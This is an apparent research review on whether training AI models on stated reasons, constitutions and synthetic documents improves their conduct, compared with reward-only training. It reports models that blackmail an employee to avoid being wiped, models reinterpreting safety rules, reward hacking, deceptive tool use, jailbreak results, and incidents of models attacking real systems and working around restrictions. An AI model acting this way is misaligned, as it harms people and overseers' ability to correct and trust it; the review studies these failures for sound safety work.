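The best evidence that the content of the rationale matters comes from a comparison of two versions, neither of which had a stock opening. The rationale named the act, such as counterfeiting money, in one version and referred to "this kind of behavior" in the other. Llama answered 75% of the alarming but harmless requests after training on the specific rationales and 63% after training on the generic ones. The other three models also did better with the specific rationales, but all four went along with slightly more harmful requests.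 A specific rationale contains more information than a generic one, but the extra information is what a reproach is supposed to contain, namely what was wrong with the particular act.

Rationales may also have helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training. On four sets of jailbreak tests, Mistral complied with 27% of harmful requests after training on statements alone, 16% after training on statements followed by rationales, and 15% after training on rationales alone. The difference was smaller in Llama and Gemma and absent in Qwen. Length is a possible confound, because a rationale contains several sentences of safety training and a statement only one.

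### Skill and disposition

The largest gains from criticism in these experiments are in skill. A model that fails a puzzle about knights and knaves has made a mistake but hasn't wronged anyone, and a critique helps by showing it how to do something it couldn't do before. The payroll assistant can already write "I have not run the tests", and its pretraining text contains plenty of explanations of why one shouldn't lie about such things, so criticism would have to change which of its abilities it uses.

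Kim and Kim's refusal experiment comes closer to this. They got much the same effect without any training by putting five example answers, two of them refusals, in an untrained model's prompt. Llama answered 83% of the alarming but harmless requests when the refusals consisted of rationales, and 59% when they also had stock statements. The untrained model could evidently already tell these requests from harmful ones. The rationales changed how far its answers depended on that difference, which is a matter of disposition. But it is a disposition to respond sensibly to other people's requests. The experiment didn't give the model a goal of its own that it could reach by deceiving someone, or a chance to do so unobserved.

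Chen and colleagues' model learned to recognize harmful answers, which is part of what a moral reproach should achieve. However, someone can recognize a harmful lie and still tell it, and knowing what people object to can even help someone deceive them. Luo and colleagues' model learned which answers reviewers like and dislike, and it used that knowledge to produce whichever kind the prompt called for. Chen and colleagues could easily test whether their model would do the same by replacing the reminder to be harmless with the words "harmful, unethical and offensive", which they had originally used to get the bad answers.

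## Experiments that teach the reasons behind a set of rules

The scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* give a model a goal that it could reach by wronging someone, which Kim and Kim's refusal experiment did not. In one scenario, a Claude model with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of such tests.

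Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the model relied on its pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

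### Training on advice to users

Training on similar scenarios reduced misconduct from 22% to 15% when the examples simply showed restraint, and to about 3% when they included ethical reasoning. To produce the transcripts with ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions to oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

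The instructions named particular values, so the better transcripts may have taught the model to oppose deception as well as reason about it. The improvement can also be narrow. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

So the researchers tried "difficult advice" data, in which the model faces no temptation. Instead, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. One user protects a regional power grid from cyberattacks and wants to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and explains why operations staff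 and executives should share the decision.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice conversations did as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behavior. In the scenario involving Kyle's affair, this model listed five options and accepted the shutdown, reasoning that the company had a right to change its priorities and that blackmail would violate basic ethical principles. Models without this training often acknowledged that blackmail was ethically doubtful, and then argued that the stakes justified it.

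This is the best evidence in the study that something general carried over, because advising a person about a power grid has little in common with reading email under threat of deletion. It is less clear that the reasons carried over. To produce the advice, the researchers had Claude draft and revise a user's question, then answer it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The misconduct rate was 2% when the researchers skipped the revision of the question and 19% when they skipped the final rewrite.

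Training on the answers before they were rewritten did almost nothing, even though they presumably already gave advice with reasons. The rewrite made the difference, and it may have added better reasons, better judgment about what to recommend, or a more consistent tone. To find out which, researchers could have Claude rewrite only the reasons in one version of the answers and only the recommendations in another.

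### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution itself, through synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each into narrower kinds, such as transcripts of a French podcast known for skepticism about AI. It then wrote documents of each kind that were consistent with a world in which the constitution exists. The researchers asked for a range of tones, including neutral and critical. A new copy of Claude revised each document, and another step filtered out poor ones.

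They started from models that had only gone through pretraining, trained them on the documents, and then added a modest amount of ordinary chat data. A collection with many fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of its text targeted the blackmail scenario. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% above, which are averages over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and come from a model that had already gone through Anthropic's full training.

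The stories were meant to convey reasons by narrating how a character reaches a decision. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI sets a boundary or handles criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the researchers say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

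Training on documents taught the contents of the constitution better than training on the same information as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents in pretraining. If it is trained to produce unfamiliar claims in a chat, it may instead learn that the assistant makes things up on that subject.

The researchers found that models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. This is some evidence that the models didn't just learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately.

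Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character called Claude. The gap persisted when they added example answers in line with the constitution, and it was also present in Claude Opus 4.5. This matters for whether the constitution works as a message, because such a model is a little like the grandmother in Macnamara's example, who overhears a demand addressed to the children. She may understand the demand perfectly and even act on it, but not as the person it was meant for.

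#### Whether the effect lasts

To see whether later training would erase these gains, the researchers gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning. They had trained one version only on generic example conversations and the other three on constitutional documents as well. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout.

The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training that pushes against the documents is a harder test, and Baines and colleagues' model failed it after only a little such training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

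Without adding any explanations, they also took ordinary training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request, and made the developer's background instructions more varied. Models trained on this mixture improved somewhat faster on the misconduct scenarios. Variety alone can therefore help a model generalize, so any comparison that adds reasons by adding new kinds of text has to account for the effect of variety.

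### The same cheese and two different values

The mathematics of training left open whether a document could change which feature of an example a model learns from. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this using example conversations that expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or just because of the taste, and the conversations were consistent with all three reasons.

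The researchers wrote two model specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by the value of affordable things and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

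Because the conversations were identical, only the documents can explain the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the documents alone didn't produce the full effect. They seem to have changed what the models learned from the conversations, much as a larger $a_1$ would in the two-feature calculation about false reports.

A developer could test this by training two copies of the payroll assistant on the same examples, all showing honest reports about tests. One copy would also train on documents explaining that the assistant reports honestly because users act on what it tells them, and the other on documents explaining that it does so because reviewers read the logs. If the cheese result carries over, the two copies would give the same reports in training but different ones to a user who never looks at a log.

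The result is strong evidence that a stated reason can direct generalization, but the reason didn't need to be good. The model generalized from attachment to America even though that is a poor explanation for liking cream cheese. A person open to persuasion might have asked whether the explanation made sense.

### Documents before demonstrations

Li and colleagues then studied misconduct. Their model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak secrets or put an employee in danger to prevent this. Their spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

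All the example conversations were single exchanges without tools. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples worked nearly as well alone. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' impression that teaching principles and demonstrating conduct work best together. However, the spec discusses the motive that the test is designed to provoke, so the test is closer to the training than the plain format of the conversations suggests.

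The advantage may also shrink as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. On Qwen3-32B, however, training on examples with written reasoning eventually worked as well, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. They acknowledge that their method might add little for a company that already does a lot of reasoning training. This test can't show whether that is true, since two models that almost never misbehave on it may still differ on a harder one.

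The examples that caught up also supplied reasons, because they included the assistant's reasoning about the spec, which the model learned to write before its answer. The result therefore doesn't show that demonstrations without reasons can catch up.

### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

Of the comparisons so far, only the one with cheese varies the reasons while keeping the rules the same. Li and colleagues also wrote three specs that shared five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained the Qwen models on equal amounts of text about each spec and then on example conversations with reasoning.

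Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the plain rules, so detail helped even without explanations. A developer who found that a longer, better-explained spec worked could easily credit the explanations for an effect that came partly from the added detail.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. The table shows how often this happened.

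| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

One would expect this if the model had learned what the rules are for. A model can usually judge an argument for a clever exception to a rule against sharing confidential files by considering the rule's purpose, but not by consulting the rule alone or a longer list of file types. Still, a model could avoid such arguments without grasping the purpose, because the documents contained many examples of people reading the rules sensibly.

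A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which told it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons, and another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third gave American interests as the reason for the other four rules. For example, it said the model must not help anyone cause serious harm, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

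When the researchers asked the models why they had made a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with American values cited American outcomes, so both had learned their reasons well enough to repeat them. But all three models behaved much alike on tests of honesty and misconduct. On the scenarios with blackmail and similar temptations, the model with American values did about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the models without a substantive reason did slightly worse.

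Several explanations could reconcile this with Li and colleagues' result. Khursheed and colleagues used a smaller model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference. Their training also didn't reduce misconduct in those scenarios under any constitution, so there was no improvement for the reasons to add to. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for a rule against harm. In Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, some models cited American interests to justify blackmailing Kyle.

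If that last point explains the difference, a reason helps only when it is a good one. That would support the view that training can work like moral communication, since a listener who understands should respond more to good reasons than to bad ones. The cheese experiment is evidence against this, because a bad reason worked well there. Researchers could test this by giving the same rule a sound justification in one spec and an equally long but irrelevant one in another.

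### Tests outside Anthropic

Most of the researchers who produced the original results worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and they used Anthropic's methods for writing documents. Google DeepMind adapted those methods to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents and chats in which Gemini shows a set of good traits. Training on the chats improved behavior on all four of Google DeepMind's alignment tests, including one in which a client tries to get an AI therapist to endorse delusions. Training on the documents helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities.

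The team didn't compare documents with and without reasons, but its failures show how easily a model can draw the wrong lesson from sensible examples. The researchers wrote conversations in which Gemini asked for clarification of unclear requests, to teach it to do the same. The trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Early versions of the model could also list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

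In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, two researchers at the nonprofit Compassion Aligned Machine Learning studied compassion toward animals, a value that most developers ignore. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents about animal welfare and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test that measures, among other things, whether a model notices harm to animals when nobody mentions it, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. In a related experiment, training on documents that mentioned only animals also made a model more compassionate toward people.

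However, the comparison is uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training text on compassion and the answers only 0.19 million. It also does not test moral reasons, because the researchers deliberately left out moral arguments. Their documents instead described concern for welfare as something that competent institutions practice and that leads to better results. A model can evidently become more compassionate through repeated association, without being told why suffering matters.

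The difference also didn't last. After 2,500 unrelated training examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both were about 52%. The unrelated examples contained no arguments against compassion, so the documents' advantage can fade even when nothing in later training contradicts them. The persistence that Kutasov and colleagues observed may depend on a much larger collection of documents, or on their later training, which rewarded similar behavior.

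### Rival explanations

#### Better data

Kutasov and colleagues say that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their biggest improvement came from rewriting answers. Google DeepMind also found that critique and rewriting seemed to be the most important step, and recommends saving the most expensive models for it. A rewrite can remove mistakes, clichés and bad advice as well as add reasons, so better data is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop from 19% to 1% as better reasons.

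This explains the cheese result poorly, because neither set of documents was better in any relevant sense, yet the two sets led to different values. It also doesn't easily explain why reasons reduced policy misuse more than subrules did, since Li and colleagues matched the length of the specs and the amount of training text.

#### Imitation of the model that writes the data

Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice data and learned from it, so its gains can't come entirely from copying a better model, as a small model's can. But Sonnet 4 wrote its final answers with the constitution in view and then learned to give them without it. In effect, it still learned by imitation, but it imitated its own best-informed answers, which were already responses to reasons.

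Which model wrote the documents also mattered in the animal welfare study. Documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, while documents from Claude Haiku 4.5, written from the same template, led to 38.4%. This gap of about eight points is larger than many of the effects that researchers would like to attribute to reasons.

#### More deliberation

A model may behave better after this training partly because it thinks longer before it acts, but what it thinks about seems to matter too. Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the model's private reasoning, so any deliberation had to appear in the reply itself. The models that chose blackmail did deliberate, and used it to justify the blackmail. In an excerpt from the less effective training data, a model in charge of boat repairs analyzes its goals and the risks at length, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence.

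Li and colleagues provide better evidence against this explanation. On both Qwen models, training on documents and then on examples worked better when the examples did not include written reasoning. The models could still have deliberated more when tested, but the examples had not trained them to do so.

#### A stronger sense of character

According to this explanation, the training works because the model learns from it what sort of character it is playing, and the reasons are one way of describing that character. Anthropic calls a general version of this idea the persona selection model. It is confident that the idea explains an important part of how AI assistants behave, but less confident that the explanation is complete.

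Several results are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when it was given another name. Stories about fictional AIs improved a model's behavior. In the animal welfare study, documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI.

A model with a coherent character may be robust even when its training includes no explanations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained 64 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a different set of six values, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how similarly each copy represented the values in its set. Then they inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Copies that represented their values more similarly tended to recover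 better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't reliably predict recovery. The values that form a coherent character for a model may therefore differ from the ones its developers would group together.

The character explanation is hard to separate from the one that credits reasons, because a person's reasons are part of their character. Someone who keeps promises because others rely on them has a different character from someone who keeps them to avoid a lawsuit. One way to test the explanations separately is to train a model on a document that vividly describes an honest and considerate AI but never says why it acts as it does. If character is what matters, this should work as well as a document with reasons. None of these studies made that comparison with documents of equal quality, and Kutasov and colleagues' uncertainty about the stories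 is partly about which explanation is right.

The difference matters for the comparison with blame. A model that responds to a reason as a reason has done something like what Fricker's neighbors do when they see why the dog mattered. If a model instead learns that "Claude is the kind of character who says such things," its developer has described a role to it rather than persuaded it. The model may still play that role well in new situations, including ones where the reason applies and no document mentions it.

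### The companies' documents

Developers have acted before this question is settled. In Claude's constitution, written for its mainline, general-access models, Anthropic favors judgment and explained reasons over bare rules. In March 2026, OpenAI described its Model Spec as a combination of background values and explicit, legible rules, and stressed that legibility gives people something concrete to examine and question. The Model Spec was therefore partly a message to the public, like Primoratz's poster, whereas Claude's constitution is addressed mainly to Claude.

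OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, made the two documents more similar. It organizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

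The documents still differ in emphasis. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Anthropic hopes that Claude will agree with the reasoning in its document. Li and colleagues' experiments support both giving reasons alongside rules and spelling the rules out, so they don't show how much detail OpenAI should have cut. Changing a document also doesn't change a model by itself. The effect depends on the training data the company makes from the document, and a single rewriting step in that process can matter more than the choice of principles.

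### Test scores and real incidents

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic has published case studies of further failures by AI agents in other settings, including altered records, a hidden code change and a mislabeled transcript.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. They were in fact connected, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic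 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In September, Anthropic judged this conduct misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. The researchers also edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the morally relevant fact, that there was a greater chance of real harm, but attacked anyway.

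Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Haiku 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, so its perfect score on that test was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

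These incidents show that a model can get a perfect score on the blackmail test and still cause harm for other reasons. The test mostly measures whether a model will do wrong to protect itself or its goals, while the models in the cybersecurity tests pursued an assigned task too far. The incidents therefore don't refute the experiments.

It would be just as wrong to attribute the improved scores to teaching the reasons. Anthropic added the documents and the advice, but it also changed its other training data, its reinforcement learning environments and its rewards, and it never released an otherwise identical Claude trained without the reasons. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 only because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the scenario. Other methods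 can also produce broad improvement, including OpenAI's reinforcement learning toward beneficial traits.

Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how much freedom people give the models, which safeguards are on, and how hard people look for incidents. The models in the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards of released products, and at least one was an internal research model outside the constitution's stated scope. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. If the number of escapes falls next year, the classifier could account for the entire drop, even if the models try just as often.

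## Experiments on how far training by scores alone generalizes

Anthropic improved its models' conduct more by explaining good conduct than by demonstrating it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI got broad improvement by using scores to reward a model for fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). Their study is the strongest evidence that a developer can change a model's conduct broadly without giving it new reasons.

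### Fifteen traits in a twentieth of the training

A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of a trait and a description of a domain, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation made the trait hard to show. In a scientific analysis, for example, truthfulness can mean clearly separating measured results from assumed ones, which the false report about the 48 tests fails to do. Each conversation also came with written criteria for a good response.

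The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. For the baseline, they trained the same starting model on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues say they did not first use synthetic document fine-tuning to bring out the behavior.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers then ran 53 independently constructed evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and similar matters. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also used tools less deceptively, although the researchers hadn't specifically trained it to behave well with tools. In one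 set of tests, its rate of deceptive tool use fell from 91% to 68%, so it was still far from reliable.

The error bars show variation between answers, not between repeated training runs, so luck in a single run could explain part of the gain. But the researchers also trained other versions on different selections of the conversations, and those improved too.

Part of the gain came from refusals. The trait-trained model refused 24% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. In cases where both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, but the two scored almost the same on the tests of scheming and of deception in the chain of thought. A refusal may be the right response in such tests, but it is little evidence of how honestly a model reports on work it has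 agreed to do.

The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the evaluations draw on data from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes them harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

### From health conversations to code

In another version, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with a gain of 11.3 points averaged over all 19. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on coding tasks designed to tempt models into it. The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations, and that model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that use physicians' criteria.

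This transfer initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues, who compare it to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model worse in general. They suggest that honesty about a diagnosis and about a program may depend on a common tendency. If so, the coding tests were more similar to the training than they look. The researchers' comparison of 13 OpenAI models modestly supports this idea. Models that did well on one alignment evaluation tended to do well on others, but the average correlation was only 0.11.

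### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

To test whether the improvement would hold when a prompt pushed against it, the researchers told both models to play a character who gives bad medical advice. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not become unresponsive to instructions in general.

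Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On one health evaluation, the score of a model that had gone through trait training fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 drop for a comparison model. On a set of general alignment questions, its score fell by 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, so this result can't be attributed to trait training.

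### Whether the training was free of reasons

The scores in this study came from written criteria, so there were reasons somewhere in the process. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives a typical formula for turning a list of criteria, called a rubric, into a reward:

$r = \sum_j w_j z_j \,/\, \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a rubric for the payroll assistant gives 2 points for admitting that the tests have not run, 1 for saying what remains to be done, 1 for brevity, and −4 for claiming a result that the log does not support. A brief admission that omits the next steps scores (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A rambling admission that includes them also scores 0.75. A brief false report scores (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75. The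 two admissions fail different criteria, but training uses only the score, which is the same for both, and applies it to every token of the reply.

The scoring criteria still mattered a great deal, even though the models received only numerical scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but scored it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

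Many scores together can convey a standard that no single score conveys. An OpenAI method trains a model to write a rubric that lets an AI judge match a reward model's preferences as closely as possible. If the judge matches them well, the reward model's scores reflected a standard that people can put into words.

Training on a score can also produce conduct that experts would recommend but the score doesn't specify. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained a tutoring model on a measure of how much the student learned. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of the model's moves, and it asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often. Its mix of moves matched an expert rubric's about as closely as the untrained model's did when a prompt included how it would be evaluated. But it still offered encouragement as rarely as before, because encouragement neither raised nor lowered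 the score.

#### Reasons the model already had

Some of the beneficial traits involve giving reasons. For example, a reply scores well on "metacognitive transparency" if it shows its assumptions and uncertainty clearly enough for a person to inspect. Scores also strengthen any thoughts in the chain of thought that tend to lead to good replies, such as "this patient may act on what I say", but the model has to come up with those reasons itself.

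Such thoughts may not influence the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that training Qwen2.5 models on scores for their final answers made them more accurate but did not reliably make their written reasoning more important to those answers. OpenAI could repeat the trait training with the chain of thought switched off to find out how much the model's own reasons contribute.

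The model's pretraining text presumably also contained many explanations of why doctors and engineers should be honest. So OpenAI's result shows that a developer doesn't have to supply reasons at this stage, but not that scores would have the same effect on a learner that had never encountered such reasons.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, nobody had directly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. Comparing the two companies' models would reveal little about the approaches, because the models differ in many other ways. A clean comparison would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same scores, and give reasons to only one copy.

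Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, came close to this with simple game-playing agents. An agent had to pick the odd one out of several objects. During training, the right object differed from the others in color, shape and texture all at once, so the agent could not learn from the reward which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that always mentioned the same feature. In the test, one object had the odd color, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color, while those trained with explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time.

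This is the two-feature problem of dishonesty and tone, and the agents could solve it with explanations but not with reward alone. But they had no prior knowledge of language and learned the words during training as patterns to predict, so the explanations are very unlikely to have persuaded them of anything.

Adding text to training examples can also change a model for reasons unrelated to what the text says. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on math problems with boxed answers, then tested whether it boxed its answers to other questions. It did so 10% of the time after training on the examples alone, and 95% of the time when each example began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}". When each example instead began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the rate was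 still 63%, and they have no explanation for this. Without this control, readers could have credited the stated policy with the whole increase.

A stricter control keeps the reasons but attaches them to the wrong examples. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) used this control for models that judge images. On one benchmark, the judge scored 0.85 with matching explanations and 0.68 with the same explanations shuffled. The benefit therefore depended on pairing each explanation with the right image.

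For the payroll assistant, a developer could train five copies with one grader and one set of tasks:

| Text the copy learns to predict after each scored reply | What the copy helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of scores alone |
| Neutral text as long as the reason | The effect of extra text |
| Reasons from other replies, shuffled | The effect of the reasons' vocabulary and style |
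| The fault or merit, without why it matters | The effect of pointing out the relevant feature |
| The fault or merit, and why it matters | The added effect of the reason |

The fourth row matters most for the comparison with blame. Lampinen and colleagues gave an agent explanations that identified the relevant feature. A developer can do the same by writing "unsupported claim" next to a score. A reproach also conveys that someone will rely on the claim.

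One author should write all the texts, because who writes them can affect the results. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to show concern for animals, rationales GPT-4.1 had rewritten produced a stronger effect than those the small model had rewritten itself, but they also lowered its scores on science questions more.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the copies soon write different replies and so get different scores. The developer could first train every copy on the same fixed set of scored replies, then let them write their own. The final test should include users who never look at a log.

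Giving reasons may add little to training by scores. *FOSSIL* (2025) compared numerical rewards with verbal feedback for an agent in a simulated environment. The two worked about equally well when the agent also learned to predict its feedback, and combining them worked only slightly better. However, the verbal feedback was about how to carry out instructions, not why to follow them.

### An agent whose caregiver leaves

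*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), an older simulation study, tested what an agent retains of a lesson when the scores stop. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a green square and a few obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A four-step trip therefore scored 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent, which was still learning, soon stopped going to the square.

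Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present. After the caregiver left, the agent learned from the predicted rewards and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped with harder grids. An agent that had learned on grids with one obstacle then had to navigate grids with five, without the caregiver. It did better than an agent whose weights were frozen when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. This makes sense because recognizing that a step deserves a reward is easier than planning a whole route, and the agent can use that recognition to learn routes it has never tried.

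These new tasks changed the route, but the goal was always a green square. The internal model also has to be accurate. When the researchers trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. It learned to walk in loops, much like the virtual dogs that Ho and colleagues' participants trained.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a *different* player reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. With the internal model, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human caregiver might more naturally give the reward as soon as the boulder moved. Their agent would then have learned to value moving boulders, because it had no way to infer that the caregiver cared about the other player.

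### What a learner can internalize from scores

A released language model resembles the frozen agent, whose habits last only because it has stopped learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner liken their internal model to the reward model in RLHF. But the developer normally keeps the reward model, so the released assistant has the habits without the standard that produced them. To check whether the assistant has also acquired the standard, a developer could continue training it with its own judgments as the only scores. If it has, it should keep reporting honestly.

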